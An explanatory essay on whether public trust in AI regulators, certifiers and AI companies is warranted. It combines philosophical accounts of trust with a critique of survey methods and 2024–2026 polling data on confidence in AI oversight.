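# Measuring whether public trust in AI oversight institutions is warranted

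## What it means for trust in an overseer to be warranted

Public trust in AI oversight is ordinary people's reliance on the bodies that are supposed to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe. Few people can inspect an AI system, and many do not notice when one has played a part in a decision about them, so they rely on somebody else having checked. Their trust in an oversight body is *warranted*, roughly, when they hold it because the body does its job well and would lose it if the body stopped doing so. Whether public trust meets that standard is partly a philosophical question, because "trust" can mean several different things. It is also a question of measurement, which involves finding out how much people trust a body and how well it performs, then comparing the two.

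An *overseer* is any body the public relies on to keep a product or system safe. Regulators are public authorities with legal powers, such as national medicines agencies. Certifiers are private or semi-public bodies that inspect a product or firm and issue a pass, a rating or a seal. AI companies are also overseers when they test their own models and decide whether to release them.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, examined the version of the Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021. Developers of many high-risk AI systems could choose between checking their own compliance and hiring an outside auditor, with public authorities playing a less direct role. A high-risk system that conforms carries the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles sold in Europe. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic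 Environment of Trust* describes a division of labor in which the public relies on the mark and regulators make sure it is reliable.

### From the public to the AI system

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argued that this kind of dependence is normal. They observed that most research on trust in AI is about a user who picks up one system, learns how it behaves and decides whether to keep using it. But members of the public are subject to AI more than they use it. They did not choose the system, often do not know it is there, and cannot switch to another, so their distrust puts no pressure on the maker. There are also far too many systems to assess one at a time. On this view, people need the assurance of expert auditors who can read the technical documentation, and who have the resources to examine a system and the authority to enforce a verdict. Knowles and Richards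 also thought that explaining a model's workings to the public could lower trust, because the explanation implies that each individual is responsible for checking the model.

Knowles and Richards's argument is theoretical. It draws on sociological work about how people come to trust large impersonal systems, and they offered no data for their thesis that distrust of AI comes mostly from missing regulation. The argument also moves the problem more than it solves it, because if people rely on a competent authority to judge AI systems, they have to judge the authority. Skill, resources and legal power are all matters of ability, and an auditor can have plenty of each and still ignore problems.

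Every guarantee ultimately depends on someone trusting someone else, so adding another body to watch the auditor only lengthens the chain of guarantees. In a lecture text hosted by the University of Cambridge, the philosopher Onora O'Neill conceded that the old question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer.

Trust in an overseer can be warranted even when trust in the AI system it oversees is not. If an excellent regulator refuses to approve a dangerous system, people have good reason to trust the regulator and none to trust the system. So what people think of AI is poor evidence of what they think of its overseers. Flanders and Nungsari (2026) similarly wrote in *Conditional Values* that trust in an AI system's competence, in technology companies, in government regulators and in scientific experts is not interchangeable. Some people may even welcome AI because they distrust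 the human institutions it could replace.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude one party holds toward another, while trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry treats this distinction as basic and adds that trustworthiness requires both competence and willingness. It also reports Russell Hardin's formula for the usual form of trust, "A trusts B to do X." Trust is rarely unrestricted. A patient may trust a medicines agency to catch a toxic pill but doubt that it will approve a good one promptly. Someone else may trust an AI company to run its safety tests but not to delay a profitable release when the results are bad. A survey that asks only whether people "trust" the agency or the company therefore doesn't measure what they trust it to do.

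In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) give a formal account of trust between a person and an AI model. They use *contract* to mean any stated or implied behavior that the person counts on, and they argue that talk of trust is incomplete until the contract is explicit. Trust in their account also requires perceived risk, so a person who sees no possible harm is not trusting, and neither is an expert who verifies a model without depending on it. A working definition of trust in an overseer is therefore a person's expectation that the overseer will do a stated job, held while the person stands to suffer if it does not.

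Trust and trustworthiness need to be kept separate because evidence about trust is easy to collect, and people keep using it as evidence of trustworthiness. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill cited a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in which 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Those numbers describe attitudes toward whole professions, and don't establish whether any given doctor, or doctors in general, deserve to be believed. O'Neill compared inferring merit from popularity to the advertiser's mistaken claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. Trustworthiness is much harder to establish than trust, because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness for it to work.

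O'Neill concluded that the empirical study of trust is "largely a distraction." That seems right about polls on their own but too strong about polls in general, because a poll becomes informative once it can be compared with the overseer's record. O'Neill's own complaint in the abstract of *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* is that pollsters study attitudes in isolation from any account of trustworthiness, and O'Neill asks for evidence of honesty, competence and reliability to link the two.

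### Four combinations

People can trust or mistrust an overseer, and the overseer can deserve trust or not, which gives four possibilities. *Is a Crisis of Trust Necessarily a Bad Thing?* (Stoker, Jennings and Norris, 2019) laid them out for governments. The table below applies the same scheme to overseers, but uses "credulous trust" for what the paper calls "compliant trust."

| | The overseer is trustworthy | The overseer is not trustworthy |
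|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | Skeptical trust | Credulous trust |
| **People mistrust it** | Cynical mistrust | Skeptical mistrust |

"Skeptical" marks the cells where people have judged correctly. The other two cells are errors, and O'Neill gave a familiar example of each. Investors, many of them professionals, handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Parents in Britain and Germany refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they mistakenly feared it, and exposed their own and other people's children to measles.

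Under this scheme, whether a fall in trust is good or bad depends on the other axis. Stoker and colleagues then placed almost 60 countries in the four cells by comparing public confidence with ratings of governance.

The table simplifies in important ways. Trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, so someone has to decide where to draw the lines, and a country or agency near a line can change cells after only a small shift. Some people also do not fit in any cell. Philosophers mostly agree that distrust is more than the absence of trust, and a person who has never heard of an AI regulator neither trusts nor distrusts it. More seriously, the table records only whether a person's attitude matches the overseer's trustworthiness, so someone can land in the "skeptical trust" cell by luck.

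### The causal definition

Jacovi and colleagues define trust in an AI model as warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, which excludes trust that is right only by luck. Their test is to imagine making the model better or worse at keeping its contract, with everything else unchanged, and ask whether the person's trust would change. If it wouldn't, the trust is unwarranted, however well the model works.

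Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Polished interfaces and accurate models tend to go together, since a project with a large budget can pay for both, but the polish doesn't make the model accurate. If an engineer quietly degraded the model and left the interface as it was, the user would go on trusting it. The user's trust is therefore unwarranted even without the change. If no one ever degrades the model, the trust will not be betrayed, and the user will never find out that it was unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues also cite a 2018 case in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

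Trust in an institution can be right by luck. Suppose a well-funded regulator has good laboratories and a good press office, and a citizen trusts it because of its calm spokespeople and official crest. The regulator is competent, so the citizen comes to no harm. If the government then cuts the laboratories but keeps the press office, the citizen will see no change and will go on trusting the regulator without good reason. The same citizen is also likely to trust a certifier that has a handsome seal but no laboratory. Being right by luck is a practical problem because the citizen will keep judging institutions in the same way.

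The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *well-grounded* trust, whose target is in fact trustworthy, from *justified* trust, which is supported by good evidence. The citizen with the crest has well-grounded trust without justification. Trust can also be justified without being well-grounded, as when an overseer forges its inspection records and convinces careful people who read every available document. Their trust is unwarranted on the causal definition, because the overseer had no trustworthiness to cause it, but the fault lies with the overseer.

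Applying the definition to institutions does raise problems that AI models do not. One is direction. Suppose an inspectorate doubles its skill at finding violations and publishes what it finds. The news fills with violations, and people may conclude that the inspectorate has lost its grip. Their trust has responded to a change in trustworthiness, which satisfies the letter of the definition, but it has gone the wrong way. Warranted trust in an overseer therefore has to rise when the overseer improves and fall when it gets worse. (Knowles and Richards expected openness about harmful AI to build trust, since it shows the system at work. That is a hopeful assumption, and people could test it.)

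Another problem is that trust may itself affect performance. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car in the hope that being trusted will make the teenager responsible, which philosophers call therapeutic trust. Something similar could happen to a regulator if firms cooperate more readily with one that the public respects. High trust and good performance would then appear together because trust improved performance, rather than the reverse. Finally, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring trust in a model, altering the model and measuring trust again, but it is much harder to alter a ministry for such a test.

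### Calibration, discrimination and responsiveness

The causal definition concerns what *would* happen, which nobody can observe directly, but researchers can measure three narrower properties. Let *p* be the share of dangerous cases that an overseer catches, and *e* the share that people expect it to catch.

*Calibration* means that people's expectations of an overseer, *e*, are close to its performance, *p*. People are credulous if *e* is well above *p* and cynical if it is well below. *Discrimination* means that people trust better overseers more than worse ones, so *e* is higher where *p* is higher. *Responsiveness* means that trust changes when performance changes. It can be measured as the change in *e* divided by the change in *p*, which equals 1 when expectations follow performance exactly and 0 when they do not change.

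An invented example shows how public trust can meet one of these standards and fail another. Elevator inspectors in Eastport catch 90 of every 100 dangerous faults, and those in Westport catch 60. People in the region expect 60 from Eastport and 30 from Westport. They discriminate well, since they know which city is better and by how much, but they are badly calibrated, since their expectations are 30 points too low for both. The next year Eastport cuts its inspection budget and its rate drops to 60. Nobody hears about it, so people still expect 60. Their trust in Eastport is now perfectly calibrated, but it is not responsive, because it did not change when performance fell. A pollster with a good measure of performance that year would find that expectations matched it exactly, but the match would be a coincidence.

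So a match at one moment is weak evidence of warranted trust, and responsiveness is the closest of the three to the causal definition. But even responsiveness can mislead. If people lose trust in government in general in the same year that an agency happens to get worse, their trust in the agency will seem to respond to its decline but will have fallen for an unrelated reason. Calibration still matters, because a family riding an elevator tonight is better off with an accurate expectation of its safety, wherever that expectation came from.

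Calibration, discrimination and responsiveness also need different data. Calibration requires expectation and performance to be measured on the same scale, and "a fair amount of trust" is not on the same scale as 60 faults in 100. Discrimination and responsiveness require only knowing whether people trust one overseer more than another, or trust it more this year than last, which ordinary survey answers can show.

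### Is trust more than prediction?

Many philosophers think that treating trust as a kind of forecast, as this section has so far, misses what trust is. Annette Baier argued that trust, unlike mere reliance, counts on the other party's goodwill and can therefore be betrayed. People who rely on an alarm clock are annoyed when it fails, but they don't feel betrayed. On Baier's account, a researcher who compares expected with actual catch rates would be studying reliance rather than trust.

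One answer is that few people expect goodwill from an agency, and that other theories of trust allow for betrayal without it. Katherine Hawley's is the most useful for thinking about overseers. In her theory, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and that they will do it, whatever their motive. Overseers have many commitments, from statutes, contracts and published promises, which would explain why people get angry at a failed regulator but not at a failed alarm clock. The belief that an overseer will meet its commitments is still a prediction, and calibration tests that part of trust.

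Baier's objection partly survives this answer, because motives affect future conduct. Hardin held that people are trustworthy when they have an interest in keeping the relationship going and so take the other side's interests into their own. Critics reply with the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes to daydream about them. They argue that he is reliable but not trustworthy. Similarly, one AI company may test its models carefully because its engineers care about the results, and another because a competitor would expose any lapse. Their records this year are identical, but the second company may become less careful if the competitor goes bankrupt. Baier proposed a test that applies here, which is whether the trust would survive if people learned what the other party is relying on to keep it going. A record of past performance does not answer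 that question, so evidence about incentives has to come from somewhere else.

Another worry is that trust tends to resist evidence. Someone who trusts his brother completely will discount a report that the brother hurt somebody, and part of what makes this trust is that he is not constantly checking. A public whose confidence follows every inspection report may therefore not trust the overseer at all, but only be tracking its record. This may be correct as psychology, but it is a weaker objection for institutions than for brothers, because nobody owes a certification company loyalty in the face of the evidence. Hardin describes trust as an estimate that people update as they learn more, which is about the right attitude to have toward such a company. Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*, use the phrase "watchful trust" for the dynamics at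 stake. It may be enough that some people watch the overseer and the rest hear from them.

### Judging by indirect signs

Philosophers have asked since at least Plato whether lay people can have warranted trust in experts. In the *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a person without medical knowledge could tell a doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. If that were true without qualification, public trust in any technical overseer would fail the causal test.

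Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was less pessimistic. He considered a novice who has no usable opinion of the subject and faces two experts who contradict each other. This situation arises in AI oversight whenever a company and an outside auditor disagree about whether a model is safe. Goldman compared the novice to a juror who did not see the crime and hears two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is. Goldman asked whether similar checks exist for intellectual experts. His distinction between being an expert and having a reputation as one shows why this is hard to answer. An expert knows a large body of truths and can answer new questions, while a reputation depends on what other people believe.

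The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* lists questions for people who have to decide anyway. Do the arguments make sense? Which expert seems more credible? Who has the numbers on their side? Does anyone have a relevant interest or bias? What are the experts' track records?

This is consistent with the causal definition, which does not require anyone to observe trustworthiness directly. Jacovi and colleagues accept expert opinion as a legitimate way for non-experts to come to trust a model. The definition does help sort good signs from bad, because a sign is informative if it would have looked different had the overseer been worse. Jacovi and colleagues apply the same rule to tests of AI models, where passing a test supports trust only if a model that could not keep its contract would have failed.

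By that rule, some of the Australian questions are more useful than others. An expert can seem credible just by speaking fluently. Agreement among many experts is good evidence if they reached their views independently, but weak evidence if they copied one another, as O'Neill noted investors often do. A track record is the sign most closely tied to performance, provided that somebody competent keeps it and the overseer does not control what goes in. Technical training does not fully protect people from misplaced trust either. Jacovi and colleagues report an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists, who understood some of the mathematics, came to place unwarranted trust in models.

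A person's trust can therefore be warranted even if they can't say why. Someone who has never read an inspection report may still live among people and newspapers that would protest if the medicines agency started approving dangerous drugs, so their trust would fall if the agency failed. Some philosophers find this standard too generous, and think that people who make themselves seriously vulnerable should be able to give reasons for their trust. They have a point about an individual deciding whether to take a drug. For a population, reliable public warnings of failure seem to matter more than whether each person can explain how those warnings work.

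People do have to be able to understand the alarm. O'Neill argued that accountability should both give institutions a reason to behave well and give everyone else evidence to judge them by, and that many systems do the second badly. Her example is the medical consent form, which satisfies the rules but which many patients cannot understand. Even if the doctors are entirely trustworthy, the form does not help anyone see that they are.

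### Agreeing on the facts and rejecting the goal

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt give reason to doubt the assumption, made so far, that mistrust of a good overseer is always a mistake. They argue that the European Commission's 2021 proposal treated "trustworthy AI" as AI whose risks are acceptable, and acceptability is a value judgment. For example, a statistician can estimate how many people would be wrongly refused a benefit in exchange for faster decisions, but no measurement settles how many such refusals are tolerable. Under the proposal, that judgment would fall mostly to technical experts, above all the developers, who have an economic interest in selling the system. Laux and colleagues contrast this expert-led model, which they call paternalistic, with a participatory one that gives lay people a part in the decision. According to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence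 Act Trustworthy?*, a summary of their work, this could include giving lay members seats on risk-assessment boards.

Someone might know a regulator's record in detail, agree with every figure in it, and still mistrust the regulator for pursuing the wrong goal. It would be inaccurate to call this cynical mistrust, though doing so would be convenient for the regulator.

Hardin's formula resolves much of this difficulty. Trust is trust to do X, and here two people have different X's in mind. A critic may correctly expect the regulator to enforce its own standard in 95 cases out of 100, and also correctly expect it not to keep risks at a level the critic would accept. Researchers can avoid this confusion by asking whether people trust the regulator to do a stated job, and asking separately whether they endorse its standard.

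The remedy has limits, because some jobs have no neutral description. No system can satisfy every formal measure of fairness at once, so "prevent unfair decisions" can mean several different tasks. An overseer can also do its job better for some people than for others. Laux and colleagues note that groups with a history of discrimination may reasonably distrust signals that the majority accepts. If an inspection regime misses more of the harms that fall on one group, that group's lower trust may be better calibrated than the majority's, but a national average will make it look like prejudice against the regulator.

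Values can also cause trust directly. Researchers have long found that people who trust the institutions managing a risk also tend to find the risk acceptable, and Laux and colleagues report evidence for both causal directions. Trust in the regulator may make people accept the technology, or people who already like the technology may trust whoever is in charge of it. In the second case, the regulator's conduct has little to do with the trust, so the trust fails the causal test. Flanders and Nungsari found, among 40,960 respondents in 24 countries, that general optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of judging AI good for humanity. The question did not mention overseers, so this is only suggestive, but it does show that much of an opinion about AI can come from more general attitudes.

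### Raising trust and placing it well

Governments and companies usually want more trust. The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI named lack of trust as a main factor holding back wider use of the technology, and the proposal that followed aimed both to reduce risk and to promote uptake. This is a legitimate aim, since needless fear of a safe technology does harm. But some ways of raising measured trust have nothing to do with safety. For instance, people initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human supervises it, whether or not that human can catch its errors.

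Madalina Busuioc and Martino Maggetti warn of "manufactured trust," which people come to hold regardless of how well a system performs. They also defend some healthy skepticism in the same text, a panel description titled *Worthy of Trust?* (2025) from a conference of the European Consortium for Political Research (ECPR). Their 2026 article of the same title, as Flanders and Nungsari summarize it, argues for calibrated trust that rests on accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness and takes account of how vulnerable people are, and rejects maximum trust as an unqualified goal of governance.

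The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies generate trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections, divided powers and independent courts all assume that officials may turn out to be incompetent or corrupt, and these protections make it safer for citizens to trust them. The same design suits AI oversight. Auditors can rotate so that none grows too close to a client. Panels can make decisions in place of a single official, who might be bribed or mistaken. A second body can hear appeals. Before a law relies on human supervisors to catch errors, someone can test whether they do. These measures have drawbacks and can work against each other. For example, an auditor who rotates away every few years takes knowledge of the system along. But each measure makes failures more likely to be discovered, and people can adjust their trust only in response to failures they know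 about.

The choice of aim changes how one reads the evidence. O'Neill remarked in 2009 that twenty or thirty years of increasingly strict accountability had coincided, in Britain and elsewhere, with falling trust in the professions and institutions under scrutiny. That is a failure if the aim is to increase trust. If the aim is for trust to match trustworthiness, polls showing the decline can't settle whether it was a success or a failure. It could be a success if the audits exposed bad work that people hadn't known about, or a failure if the work was improving and the audits were unreadable.

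## Measuring public trust with surveys

Most of the evidence on how much people trust overseers comes from surveys, which usually ask one general question. Verhoest, Latusek and colleagues (2024), in *Trust and distrust in public governance settings*, note that large cross-country surveys commonly rely on a single question. They used the version recommended by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which respondents pick a number from 0 (no trust at all) to 10 (complete trust). News polls more often offer four or five verbal answers, such as "a lot" or "not too much."

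A single question is cheap and easy to repeat, but each respondent has to decide what the overseer is being trusted to do. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a one-question American poll about the heads of major AI companies, is an extreme case because the words "in general" leave out the X in Hardin's "A trusts B to do X." One person may answer based on whether these executives tell the truth, and another based on whether they can build a safe product.

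### Competence, benevolence and integrity

The main alternative is to split the question into several. Researchers commonly distinguish three beliefs that lead people to trust an organization: that it can do its job (competence), that it cares about their interests (benevolence), and that it keeps to acceptable principles (integrity). Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and Eva Knies tested a scale built on these beliefs for government organizations in 2017. Verhoest and colleagues used a shortened version with one item per belief. Respondents rated from 0 (never) to 10 (always) how often a regulator would "perform its tasks in a very competent way," take the interests of organizations like theirs into account, and follow sound principles.

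Separate survey items on competence and integrity help because two agencies can get the same middling trust score for opposite reasons. People may think one is honest but short of inspectors, and the other skilled but too close to the industry. More money might fix the first problem and do little for the second. Separate items also help researchers decide which part of an agency's record to check. They can compare beliefs about competence with the share of violations the agency catches, while beliefs about integrity relate more closely to whether it acts on the violations it finds.

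People's trust in an AI developer can differ from their view of its capability. The Next Web reported on a poll by the research firm Public First in which China did better on AI capability than on trust. Respondents could think that China builds the best AI and still not want to give it their data.

Verhoest and colleagues' "trustworthiness" score, which combines three items, measures perceived trustworthiness. It correlated at 0.57 with general trust, where 1 is a perfect correlation. That is a strong correlation between two opinions held by the same person, but it doesn't show that either opinion is accurate.

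### Trusting and distrusting the same regulator

Most polls treat distrust as the bottom of the trust scale. Verhoest and colleagues tested this assumption in nine countries (Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Spain and Switzerland) between December 2020 and March 2021. They surveyed professionals who deal with regulators of finance, food safety and data protection, including compliance managers, politicians, civil servants and consumer associations, so the results don't describe the general public.

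People are often reluctant to admit distrust, so the researchers asked about a behavior that goes with it. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how watchful their organization should be in case the regulator's actions harmed it. If distrust were simply low trust, nearly everyone would fall along a line from high trust and low watchfulness to low trust and high watchfulness. The 752 usable answers were spread over the whole chart, and many people scored high on both. After adjusting for country, type of organization and personal characteristics, the researchers found a correlation of only −0.187, so trust accounted for about 3.5% of the variation in watchfulness.

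The finding depends heavily on the watchfulness item. The trust question was about how the regulator regulates a whole sector, while the watchfulness question was about harm to the respondent's own organization. A food company with a dirty plant has good reason to watch a regulator *because* it trusts the regulator to find the dirt. Verhoest and colleagues also concede that people may trust an agency on some tasks and distrust it on others, and that with narrower questions, trust and distrust might again look like opposites. Still, a low score on a trust question is weak evidence of active suspicion. Trust and watchfulness were more clearly opposed in data protection. The researchers suggest that insiders had less nuanced views of data protection regulators because the field was newer and its agencies less familiar, and AI regulators are newer still.

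### Ignorance, fear and missing respondents

Verhoest and colleagues dropped respondents who were unfamiliar with the regulator. Pollsters who survey the general public rarely do this, though many people have never heard of the agency that inspects their food, let alone one that inspects AI. Some will say they don't know, but others will pick a number based on how they feel about government or how the agency's name sounds. Offering "not sure" as an answer helps, and so does asking first whether people have heard of the agency and reporting the two groups separately.

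Fear also distorts answers, particularly when people are asked about their own government. Pew Research Center (2025) found that a median of 55% of adults across 25 countries had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI, and 32% did not. India had the highest share, at 89%. Supporters of the governing party tended to be more trusting, and in some countries its opponents were less likely to answer. They may have been afraid or just uninterested, but either way their silence raises measured trust. Suppose a country has 50 government supporters, 40 of whom trust the regulator, and 50 opponents, 10 of whom do. True trust is 50%. If half of the trusting opponents and half of the distrusting ones decline to answer, 45 of the 75 respondents will say they trust the regulator, or 60%.

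Pollsters can use a list experiment to estimate distrust without asking anyone to admit it individually. They give half the sample four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "I do not trust the regulator." If the second group's average count is 0.3 higher, about 30% of people distrust the regulator. The method needs a large sample and can't identify which individuals distrust the regulator.

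Refusal to take part is a problem even where nobody is afraid. Pew's American polls draw on a standing panel. In the February 2026 survey on AI, 12% of those invited had answered the original recruitment survey, 74% of those asked to join had agreed, 40% of those were still active, and 87% of the people sampled responded, for a cumulative response rate of about 3%. Pew weights the results to match the population, which corrects for problems such as having too few young people. It is harder to correct for a shortage of people who distrust institutions too much to join a panel, and the published margin of error of 1.6 percentage points does not account for that shortage.

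### What people say and what they do

People also rely on things they say they don't trust. The same survey, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% of American adults used AI chatbots, compared with 33% who had ever used one in August 2024, though the wording changed slightly. A fifth of adults used them for medical advice. Yet the share with little or no confidence in AI companies to act responsibly was 59% in both years.

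People can use AI without trusting it, so use alone doesn't show that their survey answers are insincere. Someone may use a chatbot for recipes because a bad recipe does little harm, or use one at work because the boss expects it. As Knowles and Richards pointed out, people often can't opt out of AI systems that affect them, and someone who has no alternative can rely on an overseer without trusting it. Mistrust also affects some behavior. Among the adults who did not use chatbots, 45% gave doubts about accuracy as a major reason and 54% gave concerns about their personal information. Reliance is most informative about trust when people have a real choice and something to lose.

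### What Americans say about overseers of AI

Four American polls from 2026 are useful to compare because they asked different questions. The first is the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues. The second is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the university ran with its schools of business and computing. The third, reported by Labow (2026) in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, is by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago. The fourth is Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project that also publishes advice on political messaging, so its choice of questions deserves some extra caution.

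| Poll and sponsor | Respondents and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues; Pew Research Center, funded mainly by The Pew Charitable Trusts | 5,119 US adults, February 17–23, 2026 | Confidence in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively" | 67% not too much or none; 25% some or more |
| Same survey | Same | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI "responsibly" | 59% not too much or none; 33% some or more |
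| Quinnipiac University Poll; Quinnipiac University | US adults, released September 30, 2026 | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some; 74% not so much or none |
| Labow; AP-NORC Center | 2,140 US adults, September 24–28, 2026 | Which party they trust to do a better job handling AI | 23% Democrats; 21% Republicans; 39% neither |
| Navigator Research; Navigator Research | Americans, published October 21, 2026 | Pick the three entities they most trust to regulate AI | 48% independent experts; 33% a new federal agency; 21% AI companies; 21% an international organization; 17% none of those listed |

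Confidence is low in all of them, but even the two ratings of AI companies measure different things. One question was about companies acting responsibly and the other about trust in their leaders, and the answer options differed too. The gap between Pew's 33% in February and Quinnipiac's 24% in September therefore shouldn't be read as a nine-point fall.

Pew's results show how much the answer options matter. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reported that 44% of Americans in 2025 trusted the US "a lot" or "some" to regulate AI effectively. On the confidence question, the share with at least some confidence was 29% in 2024 and 25% in 2026. Differences between the questions probably explain this gap better than a 15-point rise in trust followed by a sharp fall. "Some" was the second-highest of four answers on the trust question but the middle of five on the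 confidence question, below "quite a bit" and "a great deal." Respondents may also view "the U.S.," the wording in the trust question, more favorably than "the U.S. government," the wording in the confidence question.

Trust also depends on what an institution is being trusted to do. In Pew's survey, people had less confidence in government than in companies. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reported the opposite order from a University of Southern California (USC) survey of 2,980 Americans in October 2026. In that survey, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is in society's best interest when developing data centers, and 59% said the same of the national government. Pew's question about government is mostly about competence, while the USC question is about benevolence and covers a narrower subject.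 Americans may well think that their government means better than the companies do but is worse at its job, and a single ranking of trust could not show both views.

### Why picking three is different

Navigator's 21% for AI companies and Quinnipiac's 24% for their leaders aren't comparable, so their closeness doesn't mean that one confirms the other. One poll asked for confidence ratings, and the other asked people to pick their three favorites from a list. People rate their confidence in each body separately, so they can give high ratings to all of them or to none. When they pick three from a list, each body's share depends on what else is on the list.

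Suppose everyone in a town rates their confidence in four possible overseers on a scale of 0 to 100, giving A 90, B 85, C 80 and D 75. If a pollster asks them to pick three, they all pick A, B and C, so D gets 0% despite its high rating. In a second town, everyone gives ratings of 40, 30, 20 and 10. People there have little confidence in any of the overseers, but the poll results are the same. If the pollster removes A from the list, D's share rises from 0% to 100% in both towns, although nobody has changed their mind. The Navigator poll therefore shows that 79% of Americans did not put AI companies among their top choices, not that 79% distrust them.

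The shares are better evidence of how respondents rank the options. Independent experts came out 27 points ahead of AI companies on the same list, a large gap. But "independent experts" are not an institution with a budget, a legal duty or a record, so respondents can imagine whichever experts they like. The new federal agency does not exist either. Navigator described it as similar to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines. The 33% who chose it were trusting an idea, perhaps partly because of the FDA's reputation. Nobody can test whether that trust is warranted until the agency exists.

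### Trust outside the United States

In 2025, Pew also asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reported that a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% trusted the US and 27% trusted China. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) put the sample outside the US at 28,333 adults, interviewed by phone between January 8 and April 26.

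The ranking was very different a year later. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presented a 37-country survey conducted between February and June 2026. According to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), the median in seven middle-income countries was 43% for China, 35% for the US and 34% for the EU. The 2025 and 2026 medians come from different sets of countries, so comparing them can't show whether China has overtaken the EU. The 2025 set included nine EU members, while the places where people preferred China in the 2026 set included Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka.

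These answers may have little to do with regulation. The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation* noted that people who viewed the EU favorably were consistently more confident in it as a regulator, and that the same was true of the US and China. Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, linked China's 2026 results to its rising popularity in many middle-income countries. IT-Online reported that European supporters of right-leaning populist parties trusted the US more and the EU less. Most respondents in the 25 countries probably hadn't compared three sets of AI rules and were more likely saying how they felt about three foreign powers, though some may like the EU because of how it regulates technology.

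The same difficulty arises with companies. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants, but a person can dislike a company and still expect it to test its products properly.

### The partisan reversal

General attitudes also seem to affect how Americans see their own government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compared answers from August 2024, under Joe Biden, with answers from February 2026, under Donald Trump. Each party's figures include independents who lean toward it.

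| Not too much or no confidence in... | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | All adults, 2024 | All adults, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% | 62% | 67% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% | 59% | 59% |

The national figure for companies did not change, because the two parties moved six or seven points in opposite directions. Trust in government rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats, leaving Republicans the more trusting party. Both groups were judging the same government over the same 18 months. If it got better at regulating AI, Democrats moved in the wrong direction, and if it got worse, Republicans did. If its performance stayed the same, neither group had reason to change its view. So unless the two parties were judging different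 things, at least one of them failed the test of responsiveness.

Party loyalty is the obvious explanation. Suppose that having the other party in the White House adds *L* points to a group's low-confidence figure, and that everyone's figure also drifts by *T* points. Then *T* − *L* = −9 for Republicans, who gained the presidency, and *T* + *L* = 20 for Democrats, who lost it. Solving these gives *L* = 14.5 and *T* = 5.5, which means a fairly large loyalty effect and a modest general decline in confidence would produce these numbers. Two unknowns can always fit two figures, so this doesn't prove the explanation, but the timing supports it. IT-Online reported that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI in Pew's 2025 survey, so the reversal had already happened by that spring, when the new administration had little record to judge.

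Trump's administration did have some record, though. He revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office. A Democrat who thought the order was making AI safer had a reason to lose confidence immediately, and a Republican who thought it was useless paperwork had a reason to gain some. Loyalty also explains the figures for companies less well, because no president runs them. The parties agreed about companies in 2024 but were 12 points apart in 2026. People may have come to associate the companies with the administration, or expected it to supervise them differently.

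Republicans and Democrats may also want different things from regulation. Labow reported that similar shares of both parties gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but that they disagreed more about the environment and competition with other countries. "Effectively" could therefore mean different things to the two groups, and both could be right by their own standards. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin reported that 68% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, so a desire for less regulation does not fully explain why Republicans are satisfied.

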